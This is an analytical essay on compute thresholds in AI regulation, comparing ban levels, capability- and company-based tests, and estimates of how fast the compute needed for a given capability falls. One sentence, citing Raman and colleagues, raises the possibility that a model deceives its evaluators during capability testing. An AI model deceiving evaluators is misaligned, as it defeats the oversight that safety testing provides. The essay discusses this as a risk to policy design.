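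Some of the plans also limit how fast a cluster of chips may calculate, which makes their high bans stricter than they look. *A Narrow Path* prohibits more than 10^19 operations per second, and at that speed a run would need over three years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher, so a run could reach his ban threshold of 10^27 FLOP in about four months.

Miotti's numbers are the hardest to reconcile. If methods improve threefold a year, a ban set at 10^24 in October 2023 should have fallen to about 2 × 10^23 by April 2025. *A Narrow Path* instead gives 10^27. He doesn't seem to have abandoned the lower figure, since the September 2025 text of *Taking control* still recommends it. The licensing stage and speed limit in *A Narrow Path* may serve some of the purpose of the low ban in *Taking control*, but the gap is too large for that to explain it fully.

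The reasons in *Taking control* don't justify a specific number either. Miotti describes 10^24 as around the size of ChatGPT. He cites a 1998 forecast of when computers would match the human brain, GPT-4's high marks in professional exams, and experts who expected human-level AI within a few years. He also notes that the great majority of AI development needs far less compute. These may be reasons to worry about the largest models of 2023, but they would support 10^23 or 10^25 about as well. MIRI gives more specific reasons for its lines, but most concern what inspectors can monitor and what hobbyists do. Both plans rely on judgment about how dangerous a given amount of compute is.

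### Costs, hidden chips and consent

MIRI's draft would let models that millions of people already use continue, which answers the common objection that a ban at 10^24 FLOP would outlaw them. The ban would still affect their successors and, more slowly, the models themselves. Post-training would be limited to 10^23 FLOP, which is only about 3% of what DeepSeek used in the main stage of training V3, and a thousandth of a 10^26 run. Developers could make small repairs to a large model but might not be able to keep it up to date for decades, which is how long Scher and colleagues think the halt might last. The technical body could exempt medical technology and self-driving cars, among other things. Scher and colleagues accept that the world would still lose beneficial AI, and that industry and financial markets would suffer.

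The monitoring line would cover even small training runs. If 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, a run at the monitoring line of 10^22 FLOP costs about $10,000. A cluster of 16 H100s, which MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares to what a well-funded university laboratory has, reaches 10^22 FLOP in a week. Under the draft, a university that wanted to train one model on such a cluster for two weeks would need American and Chinese inspectors on site. So would anyone training the 600-million-parameter model in the European Commission's comparison, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Exemptions could reduce this burden, but a rule that depends on many exemptions is harder to verify.

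A low line is also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can mostly spot data centres with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, if nobody is hiding them. A data centre with 1,000 has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. At the speed MIRI assumes, 100 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about four months but would take 32 years to reach 10^26. Satellites could therefore be much more useful for policing a ban at 10^26 than one at 10^24. MIRI would also look for the chips through sales records, inspections and informants. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of the world's 20 million advanced AI chips might remain unaccounted for after a thorough search of this kind.

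A reader of MIRI's post on the forum LessWrong argued that if 10^20 FLOP turned out to be enough for superintelligence, no government could enforce a ban, because that much training would take about 27 hours on one H100. The reader concluded that a plan should avoid depending on a ban. Lowering the line therefore stops helping once dangerous training needs so little compute that a limit can't be enforced. Research limits are supposed to keep the compute needed above that level, so if they fail, the plan fails too.

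Governments would also have to agree. Another reader pointed out that 10^24 is a tenth of the EU's upper line and a hundredth of California's, so officials may dismiss it as extreme. The reader also suspected that legislators had chosen the existing numbers for political convenience. MIRI replied that its post had concentrated on safety. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist.

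Supporters of a low line propose reaching an agreement in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then warn each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. MIRI thinks a crisis or a near miss could speed this up. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall threefold a year, and warheads did not get easier to build at that rate during arms negotiations. If it does, the line has to drop to a third of its level for each year of negotiation to keep the same margin of safety, and a lower line covers more developers and is harder to police.

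## The view that compute is the wrong thing to regulate by

Some writers object to compute thresholds, whether rising or falling, because they think no number of FLOP will separate dangerous models from harmless ones for long. They want regulators to look at what a model can do, or at the company that builds it. Sara Hooker and Dean Ball both argued this in 2024, though neither would ignore compute entirely. Hooker would keep it as one measure among several, and Ball would accept reporting duties for frontier developers.

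### Small models that beat large ones

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls the compute thresholds of the time "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". When she wrote the paper, she headed the research arm of Cohere, which develops language models and so has a stake in the rules. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* presents her argument to policymakers.

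Her main evidence is that models have improved without getting bigger. Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters, performed worse than Llama-3 8B, Gemma 27B and Command R 35B. BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, performed worse than Aya 23 8B, which has less than 5% as many. Command R and Aya are Cohere's own models. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, the average score of the best models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from 38.59% to 77.15% in about two years.

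Hooker credits cleaner data, better fine-tuning and distillation. She also points to ways to improve a model after training, such as letting it search documents or use software tools, which add little or no training compute. A FLOP count also doesn't measure what the developer did to make the model safe, so a compute threshold treats two models trained with the same compute alike even if only one has had safety training.

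She doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. Studies of scaling often rest on fewer than 100 models, since each data point requires a training run. Skill at writing code has improved predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other skills have improved erratically. A legislature that sets a compute threshold in advance has to extrapolate furthest for abilities that no model has yet shown.

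The US executive order set a lower threshold for biological models, the only threshold written for a particular danger. By mid-2024 a protein model called xTrimoPGLM had exceeded it sixfold, but Hooker saw no sign that such models were much riskier than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with a relative one. Each year, regulators would rank models on an index of several measures, including tests for the dangers they are worried about, and examine the top 5% to 10%. They could rank specialised models separately. The European Union sets its poverty line in a similar way, at 60% of median income, so it moves with incomes.

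A relative threshold would give new safety institutes a steady supply of work, but it compares models with each other rather than with a level of harm. If regulators examined the top tenth of models each year, they would examine some even when all were harmless, and would miss most of the dangerous ones when half were dangerous. The selection also depends on which models regulators rank. If 10,000 variants of open models counted, the top 5% would be 500 models.

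### The 2024 evidence two years later

Hooker's examples compare parameters, but the laws count operations, and a small model trained on enough data can use as many operations as a larger one. Epoch AI explains in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that developers now train small models on more data than they once did because small models are cheaper to run. To match Falcon 180B's training compute, Llama-3 8B would have had to process more than 22 times as many tokens. It may not have done so, but its parameter count alone doesn't show whether it did.

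The comparisons also mostly set a newer small model against an older large one. They are good evidence that the same compute produces more ability over time, which MIRI already assumes in proposing a threshold that falls. But they don't show small models reaching new abilities before the largest models of their own time, and the case for compute as a first filter depends only on the largest models getting there first. Hooker's later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, repeats the Falcon and BLOOM examples, so it doesn't provide that evidence either.

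One of her complaints is now out of date. In 2024 she wrote that no deployed model met the 10^26 threshold, and she worried that it might turn out to be "decorative". Maldonado writes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that Grok 3 became the first model to pass it in February 2025.

Her complaint that nobody had justified the numbers still stands. Illinois has since adopted California's definition, including its 10^26 threshold, and a draft federal bill uses the same figure, but Maldonado finds no strong technical basis for it. However, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that, starting in 2027, a California agency must report each year on whether the thresholds need updating.

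Hooker also objected that the laws didn't explain how to count FLOP. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines answer several of her questions, including how to treat mixture-of-experts models, but the answers remain disputed. The Commission doesn't count failed experiments, whereas *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that leaving out discarded branches of a training run lets developers hide much of their work. Whichever rule applies, regulators mostly have to trust the developer's own figure. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have no independent technical way to check it.

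### A cost that every developer tries to cut

In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball contrasts the business incentives under AI compute thresholds with those under the Dodd-Frank Act, a US law that regulates banks differently according to their capital. Banks generally want to grow even if growth brings more rules. AI developers, however, already have a reason to use less compute, because it is an expense, and a threshold gives them another.

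Compute also keeps getting cheaper, which Ball thinks leaves regulators with two bad choices:

- **Keep the line where it is.** Startups and other small developers gradually come under rules written for the most advanced models.
- **Raise the line with the frontier.** Only the largest firms remain covered, while smaller ones soon reach the same abilities with less compute.

*Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* notes that models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on important tests 18 months after its release. GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters.

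The first choice causes trouble because chips get cheaper, and the second because methods improve. A law that adjusts its threshold for the price of compute therefore solves only half of Ball's problem. Heim and Koessler see promise in "effective compute", a measure that gives a FLOP more weight when it is used with more efficient methods. That would address the other half, but regulators would need to agree on how fast methods are improving.

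Forecasts support Ball's expectation that a fixed threshold will cover a growing number of models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with more models added each year than the year before. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. But these projections count models, while Ball is worried about the burden on developers. A threshold could cover 80 models without affecting any startups if ten established companies each released eight of them.

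Ball also warns that developers may learn to spread a training run over many data centres, though he says it isn't clear how far they can take the technique. Suppose a cloud company must check the identity of any customer who uses 10^26 FLOP. A customer who splits such a run equally among four companies uses 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP at each, so none of them has to check. The run still totals 10^26 FLOP, so the law still applies to the developer. But splitting the run makes a dishonest developer harder to catch, which matters a great deal for a treaty between rivals and less for a law that covers a handful of well-known firms.

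### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest that the law should single out companies instead of models. Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, though they offer the figure only as an illustration. They count five to ten US firms that build frontier systems. The proposal targets the largest firms, although in 2024 Ball doubted that a threshold covering only those firms would add much, because they already took safety seriously.

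They argue that some of the worst risks don't come from any one model's properties. A spy might steal a new training method, or an employee might sabotage a laboratory's security systems. A company might have one model that acts skilfully on its own but knows nothing dangerous about biology, and a weaker model that has that knowledge. The danger would come from using them together, and a test of either model alone could miss the danger.

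Rules about companies also avoid some awkward definitions. A law that requires a safety report for every new model has to define when an updated model counts as a new one. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its systems, however it divided them into models.

Automated research could make the definitions even harder to write. Suppose a model above the compute threshold discovers a more efficient design, and the company uses that design to train a successor below the threshold. A legislature that regulates by compute would have to decide whether the first model's obligations also apply to the successor, and what to do if human researchers contributed to the discovery. A law that covers the company avoids these questions.

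On this view, AI regulation should follow the model of banking rather than medicine. Regulators can approve drugs individually because a drug seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. They supervise the bank itself, rather than just its products, because something the bank does elsewhere can make those products risky overnight. An AI service that its developer keeps updating and attackers keep probing is more like a bank.

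These are good reasons to impose duties on whole companies, but they don't show that spending should decide which companies. A law could impose the same duties on any developer that has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this as a sensible intermediate step. They prefer a spending test because they expect the leading companies and their budgets to change more slowly than the models do. But if budgets keep growing, a fixed $1 billion threshold will also cover more firms each year, which is the problem Ball found with a fixed FLOP threshold. Legislators may at least find a budget easier to follow than a training method.

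### Capability tests and company tests compared

Capability is the more direct substitute for compute. Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, write a definition of frontier models based on the abilities that matter for catastrophic risks, and update it regularly. The three kinds of test differ in timing, effort and blind spots:

| | Training compute | Tested capability | Company spending or revenue |
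|---|---|---|---|
| When a regulator can apply it | Before training, from the plan for the run | During training at the earliest, and more reliably afterwards | Before training, from accounts and budgets |
| What it costs to apply | A calculation, and an audit if the regulator doubts it | Expert tests for each danger, with new ones when the model or its tools change | A check of the accounts, including those of related firms |
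| What it misses | Capable models trained with little compute | Abilities that testers don't look for or fail to bring out | Small or new developers, and people who modify a downloaded model |

Capability tests come too late for some purposes. The developer of a model worth stealing has to secure its laboratory before training ends. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous tendencies may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. They also argue that a company covered by the law only if it finds a dangerous ability has a reason not to look. A law with a compute or spending threshold can require the company to test its model whatever it expects to find. That is why Heim and Koessler call the debate over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds "misguided". In their view, capability tests supplement a compute threshold rather than replace it.

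A test can also make a model look weaker than it is, since a user may later add tools, documents or more time to reason. Hooker treats the large gains from such post-training techniques as a reason to distrust training compute, but they are an equally good reason to distrust a test of the bare model. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call capability an imperfect proxy for risk and recommend setting limits with a margin of safety. They also examine the possibility that a model deceives its evaluators, which no margin would reliably cover.

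Independent testers could catch some of a developer's mistakes, but they need access to the model and permission to test it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) finds that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, and that more than 350 researchers and advocates have asked for legal protection to do it. A law that relied on capability tests would have to guarantee that access.

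Tests based on a company's characteristics, such as its spending, are cheaper to apply and harder to evade. A developer could try to evade one by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one. Because there are so few frontier firms, Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such a split to be obvious.

The harder problem is that a company with a research budget below $1 billion could still build a capable model. Even at a hypothetical price of $10 per chip-hour, the main stage of training DeepSeek-V3 would have cost only about $27 million. DeepSeek's total research budget could be far higher, because it also covers staff, experiments and other models, but a training run of that size doesn't require a budget of $1 billion. A compute threshold can miss the same developer. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out in October 2025 that DeepSeek's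 latest models fell below California's compute threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Which developers a law covers also depends on whether it measures revenue or spending. A new laboratory may spend billions before it sells anything, so a revenue test would miss it but a spending test wouldn't. California's SB 53 uses revenue. A California Assembly committee had proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare startups, and the final law sets it at $500 million. Built In's *Will California’s New AI Law Lead to National Standards — or Chaos?* objects that lean startups with frontier-level compute can now take risks with little oversight. Michigan's House Bill 4668 uses spending instead of a compute threshold. It would cover any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million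 on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

SB 53 combines a compute test with a revenue test, so it has the gaps of both. According to the legal publication Lawfare, developers of models above the compute threshold must publish basic information, but most reporting duties begin only once revenue also exceeds $500 million. A rich company whose models all stay below 10^26 FLOP is therefore exempt, and a startup above 10^26 FLOP with little revenue is exempt from most of the duties. A law that applied when a developer met either test would cover both companies. It would also cover more companies with harmless models, including large ones that do only modest AI work, unless it counted only spending on AI.

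Even an either-or rule would miss a small group that trains a dangerous model cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that regulating the largest companies wouldn't be enough if such models became common, and that they have no "very good answer". They argue that strict controls on owning and using capable models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. They would instead spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using the most advanced models for defence. They would still regulate the leading companies because the newest dangers could appear there first, which supporters of a rising line also argue.

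## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

A small group can train a dangerous model only if it can get enough compute, and the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling as methods and data improve. Researchers call the factor by which it falls each year "algorithmic progress", although much of the improvement may come from better data. Their central estimates of this factor range from about 2 to 60, partly because the evidence is thin and partly because researchers use the same term for two different quantities.

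### Catch-up and frontier progress

Catch-up progress is the speed at which the least compute needed to match an existing ability falls. If one developer is the first to reach an ability, with a training run of 10^25 FLOP, and another matches it a year later with 10^24, the compute needed has fallen tenfold in a year. Anyone with release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute can measure this.

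Frontier progress is how much the most advanced models improve at a given compute budget because of better methods and data. It is harder to measure because it involves a comparison with training runs that never happened. Measuring progress between 2018 and 2025, for example, would require training a model with 2018's methods and 2025's compute. Researchers usually train small models with old and new methods instead, and extrapolate to larger ones. They often report the result as effective compute, so that a run of 10^25 FLOP with methods ten times as efficient counts as 10^26 FLOP.

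Distillation is one reason the two rates differ. A developer who trains a small model on a stronger model's outputs can match the stronger model with less compute, but probably can't surpass it that way. Epoch AI points out that if nobody has yet trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities without enabling a 10^25 FLOP run to achieve higher ones. Imitators also know that the capability is achievable, and sometimes they know how the leader achieved it.

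A regulator worried about spread needs the catch-up rate, which determines when developers with smaller budgets can reproduce a danger that already exists. The frontier rate is more useful for predicting when the largest developers will produce a new one. A regulator who used the frontier rate to predict spread would probably expect small developers to catch up later than they will.

### Threefold a year, from 2012 to 2023

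The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They gathered published results for hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a statistical model to their performance, size, amount of training data and date. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is close to a threefold fall each year. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval for the yearly fall runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

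This figure is now mainly useful as history. It covers only pre-training, and only the period before reasoning models appeared. For about half of that period, developers used designs they have since abandoned.

Ho has since conceded that one of his papers assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. The laboratories with the most compute may also have the best methods, which would make it hard to tell which of the two made a model better. Parker Whitfill, who raised this objection, argued that the assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as low as one-ninth of the estimate.

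### Putting many tests on one scale

Long-run estimates are difficult because models soon score close to 100% on any one test, after which it can't tell them apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by combining 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests. They assumed that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the test's difficulty, D:

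score = σ(α(C − D))

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%, and α sets how sharply scores rise on that test. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models took several of the tests, fitting C and D to all the results together makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test.

The next step relates capability to training compute, F:

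C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much capability a given proportional increase in compute adds, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models of the same generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among the models that set new records for capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

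e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Because k is in the exponent, small errors in it change the estimate a lot. The first two Llama generations imply fivefold and fourfold falls in the compute needed, but Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold fall. If extra compute adds less capability, better methods must explain more of the improvement. Across the three generations, the confidence intervals run from no progress to fiftyfold, and k was estimated from only 12 models.

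The main estimate leaves out distilled models, so it measures frontier progress more than catch-up. Including them changed the result only slightly, to about fivefold. Ho and colleagues also looked directly for models that matched earlier ones with less compute. This method gave a median of tenfold, with individual results from twofold to 400-fold, and they considered it less reliable than their main one. A simple regression on compute and release date gave twentyfold.

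Developers might also tune their models to well-known tests, which would make progress look faster than it is. To check, Ho and colleagues compared tests that leading developers report in their announcements with other tests. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported tests, which is less than three months of progress at the usual pace of 0.55 units a year, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Tuning probably doesn't explain most of the measured progress, although 19 tests are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

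### A line through the cheapest models

The highest of the main estimates comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, the first author of MIRI's draft agreement. He measured catch-up directly in models released between 2023 and 2025. He took training compute from Epoch AI's estimates and capability from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten widely used tests.

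Scher picks a score and looks for models that reached it with less compute than any model before them. He then fits a line through those models. Suppose, with invented data, that four models reach a score of 40:

| Release | Training compute (FLOP) | On the line? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 8 × 10^24 | Yes, as the first to reach the score |
| April 2025 | 2 × 10^25 | No, because the January model used less |
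| July 2025 | 2 × 10^24 | Yes, as the new minimum |
| January 2026 | 5 × 10^23 | Yes, as the new minimum |

The minimum falls from 10^24.9 to 10^23.7 in a year. That is a drop of 1.2 orders of magnitude, or sixteenfold.

Because the method keeps only the models that used the least compute, it is vulnerable to underestimates of compute. A model with too low a figure becomes part of the line, while one with too high a figure usually drops out. If the last model in the example had really used 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP, the compute needed would fall 6.4-fold a year. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates of around 200-fold, largely because the database had wrong compute figures for a couple of models.

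He repeated the exercise for scores from 5 to 60 in steps of five. The results ranged from twofold a year at a score of 50 to about 30,000-fold a year at a score of 45, with a median of sixteenfold. He also averaged the slopes, weighting each score by judgment, and got 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

The median is the safer summary, because the average depends heavily on the result at 45. Without that score, the average is about 25-fold with the same weights. The line at 45 begins with Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI that used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with an estimated tenth as much, but methods did not become ten times as efficient in that week. Removing Grok 3 still leaves a rate of more than 3,000-fold at that score, which seems too high to reflect better methods alone.

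As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and performed better. Training compute therefore fell elevenfold, a rate of about 46-fold a year. But he chose these models partly because both were near the lowest compute for their ability when they came out, so the comparison is weak evidence of typical progress.

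Scher's best guess, taking the rest of the literature into account, was that the compute needed for a given capability would fall twentyfold over the following year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

### Objections to the estimate

In the discussion under Scher's post, a reader argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B largely explained the results. Both were trained with unusually large amounts of compute, so the reader thought later models would almost inevitably look efficient by comparison. Scher reran the analysis without either model. The median stayed at sixteenfold and the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold. The reader accepted that the claim was wrong, but still thought the drop in the average was large for removing what was probably one influential model.

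The reader also questioned what the scores mean. Developers may have tuned newer models more closely to popular tests, and test questions leak into training data over time. Scher accepted both as important limitations. His index also gives a lot of weight to recent tests of skills, such as using software tools, that hardly anyone trained models for in 2023. This makes older models look worse and progress since then look faster.

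Scher and the reader found it harder to agree about reasoning training. A reasoning model writes out long intermediate steps before it answers, which can raise its score without more training compute but makes it more expensive to run. Scher himself estimated that running the index on the small Qwen3 model costs about $38, compared with $3.40 for the larger, older model. But he argued that better training methods of any kind count as progress, and that running costs are usually small compared with what a malicious group could spend. He cited a paper in which AI models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The reader thought models were still far from causing a catastrophe, and that running costs do matter for the economically useful tasks they can do now.

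Scher has the stronger argument for a regulator worried about capabilities spreading. Someone who wants a model for one attack can afford to run it at length, while a company with millions of users may not be able to. But with reasoning training, the total cost of using an ability falls less than the training compute does.

Scher and the reader ended up closer than they began. The reader agreed that threefold a year was too low an estimate for catch-up progress, and Scher had never claimed much confidence in any particular figure.

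### A forecast that came due in September 2026

Both also made checkable forecasts of the least training compute that any model would have used to reach a score of 65 on the index by 29 September 2026. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, had scored 65.9 after using an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentyfold fall, and the reader about 3 × 10^23, a fall of nearly thirteenfold.

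The forecast's date has passed, but current scores can't settle whether it was right, because Artificial Analysis has changed the index and a score of 65 on the old scale doesn't correspond to 65 on the new one. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.3 in September 2026, the two leading models scored 53, and by the end of the month the highest score was 58. Applied to the new scale, the forecast would require a small model to beat every model in the world.

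Someone could still settle the question by running the ten tests from the 2025 index on the most efficient models of 2026. It would be easier to find DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score on the current index and look for the model that matches it with the least training compute, but the new index measures a different mix of abilities. Either method would depend on compute estimates for small models whose developers may not publish enough detail.

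Even a clean result might not tell the competing rates apart:

| Yearly fall | Compute needed by September 2026 (FLOP) | In Scher's 80% interval (1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24) | In the reader's 80% interval (6 × 10^22 to 10^24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 1.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Tenfold | 3.8 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes |
| Twentyfold | 1.9 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes |
| Sixtyfold | 6.3 × 10^22 | Yes | Yes |

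Scher's interval contains all four rates, while the reader's interval narrowly excludes the threefold rate. The reader also expected the test to overstate catch-up progress, because tuning models to the index could reduce the compute needed to reach a given score more than it reduces the compute needed for the ability being measured.

### Two estimates that rest on judgment

Anson Ho reviewed the field for Epoch AI in 2026. His best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", but finds it telling that such different methods are all consistent with a severalfold fall each year. He also compares two OpenAI models that used about the same training compute. The 2025 model gpt-oss-20b did much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. From the way GPT models'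 scores rise with compute, he estimates a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

Ho's tenfold figure is meant to include post-training, which is the part researchers know least about. Epoch AI has estimated that the first reasoning models improved on science and mathematics tests by as much as they would have with a tenfold increase in training compute. But that estimate covers only one improvement, and developers publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to calculate a trend.

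Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the compute needed for a given capability was falling by a factor of about four a year. He described a steady supply of "compute multipliers", most of them around 1.2-fold, some twofold and an occasional one tenfold. In 2020, his team had estimated a factor of 1.68 a year. Amodei knows about methods that outsiders don't, but he gave no data for the 2025 figure.

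His figure also appears to cover more than training methods. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that it probably counts some improvements twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, then buys more chips. The larger number is harder to coordinate, so the share drops to 40%, and engineers later restore it to 60%. The company might count that as a 1.5-fold improvement in its algorithms, although the only change since the start is that it owns more chips. Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, adds that fourfold a year for seven years would come to about 16,000-fold, which he finds unbelievable.

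For a threshold in FLOP, this kind of improvement shouldn't count at all, because it lowers the price of each operation without reducing the number of operations needed. Amodei's guess may therefore overstate how fast the required FLOP falls at the frontier, and it isn't an estimate of catch-up.

| Estimate | Evidence | Yearly fall | Range given | Closest to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Hundreds of models, 2012–2023; pre-training only | About 3× | 1.5–64× | A historical average |
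| Ho and colleagues, main method | Test scores combined into one scale, with three Llama generations | 6× | 1–50× | Frontier progress |
| Ho and colleagues, direct method | Cheaper models that match earlier ones | 10× (median) | 2–400× | Catch-up |
| MIRI (Scher) | The cheapest models at each score, 2023–2025 | 16× (median), 57× (weighted average); own view 20× | 2–200× | Catch-up |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho's review) | Judgment based on published estimates | 10× | 2–50× | A mixture |
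| Amodei | Judgment based on company experience | 4× | None | Frontier progress, including better use of chips |

For catch-up, a 10- to 20-fold yearly fall in the compute needed fits this evidence better than either a 3-fold or a 60-fold fall. The 3-fold figure leaves out post-training and distillation, and the 60-fold figure depends heavily on a single score. The plausible range is still very wide.

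### Gains that grow with the size of the run

If training methods became ten times as efficient every year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as those of OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out nearly six years earlier. Ho finds that hard to believe, because the designs of the two models aren't that different.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the missing efficiency by removing improvements, such as a better way to encode word order, one at a time from a small modern language model. Most had saved less than a third of the compute. Their savings also overlapped. Removing four of them separately suggested a combined gain of about 3.5-fold, but removing all four together showed a gain of only 1.33-fold.

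Much more of the gain came from replacing the LSTM, the leading design for language models before 2017, with the transformer. This improvement grew with compute. According to Epoch AI's review, which cites the first version of the paper, a transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold, or about 2.23-fold a year.

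The reason is that error falls faster with compute in one design than in the other. In a revised version of the paper, Gundlach and colleagues fit the part of the error that training can remove with

error = A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute and A is a constant for each design. The exponent α is 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for an LSTM. An LSTM that matches the transformer's error therefore needs compute that grows as the transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. Each time the transformer gets 10 times as much compute, the LSTM needs about 24 times as much to keep up, and the efficiency gap widens 2.4-fold. Between 10^15 and 10^23 FLOP this happens eight times over, which widens the gap more than a thousandfold.

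A change in how developers divide compute between model size and training data also matters more at large scale. Until 2022, they followed OpenAI guidance that led them to build models too large for the amount of data. "Chinchilla" scaling, named after a Google DeepMind model, corrected this with smaller models trained on more data.

The revised version puts the total gain by 2023 at 3,360-fold for a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 2.1-fold a year. These two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. But the experiments used less than 10^18 FLOP, so the result depends on a long extrapolation. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way, the estimated total gain ranged from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold.

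The historical rate of threefold a year may partly reflect larger models rather than new algorithms. Byrnes gives a thought experiment in which developers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then only build bigger models. By 2025 the advantage over LSTMs has grown tenfold, and a researcher could record that as seven years of algorithmic progress, although nobody has improved an algorithm since 2018. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with a series of ever larger modern models, whose efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but does not grow relative to ordinary transformers.

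The advantage of transformers over LSTMs doesn't help a small developer match last year's best transformer. Scale-dependence is therefore a good reason not to project the 2012 to 2023 rate into the future, but it is a much weaker objection to Scher's estimate, because the models he compared, from 2023 to 2025, came after both the move to transformers and the Chinchilla correction. The fast catch-up he measured, if it is real, must have another explanation.

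### How much comes from better data

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that most of the fall in compute needed for a given capability comes from better data. Developers once trained models on barely filtered web pages. They now filter heavily, pay experts to write examples, and use strong models to produce training text for the tasks they care about. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025. Developers would be unlikely to spend so much if better data didn't improve their models.

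These gains can be large with distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, as estimates of training compute usually do. Excluding it makes sense when measuring catch-up, since an imitator doesn't have to train the stronger model again.

Byrnes divides progress since 2018 into several kinds of improvement, and his breakdown also leaves a lot for data to explain:

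- **The core learning method**, apart from the transformer itself: probably less than tenfold in total, or about 30% a year.
- **The ability to handle long texts:** important, but he can't put a number on it.
- **Fitting the software to particular chips:** perhaps 3-fold to 20-fold for a given setup, but with a ceiling, since nobody can use more than 100% of a chip.
- **Better data, including distillation:** large, but he doesn't know how large.
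- **New abilities**, such as reasoning at length or working with images: real progress that efficiency doesn't measure well.

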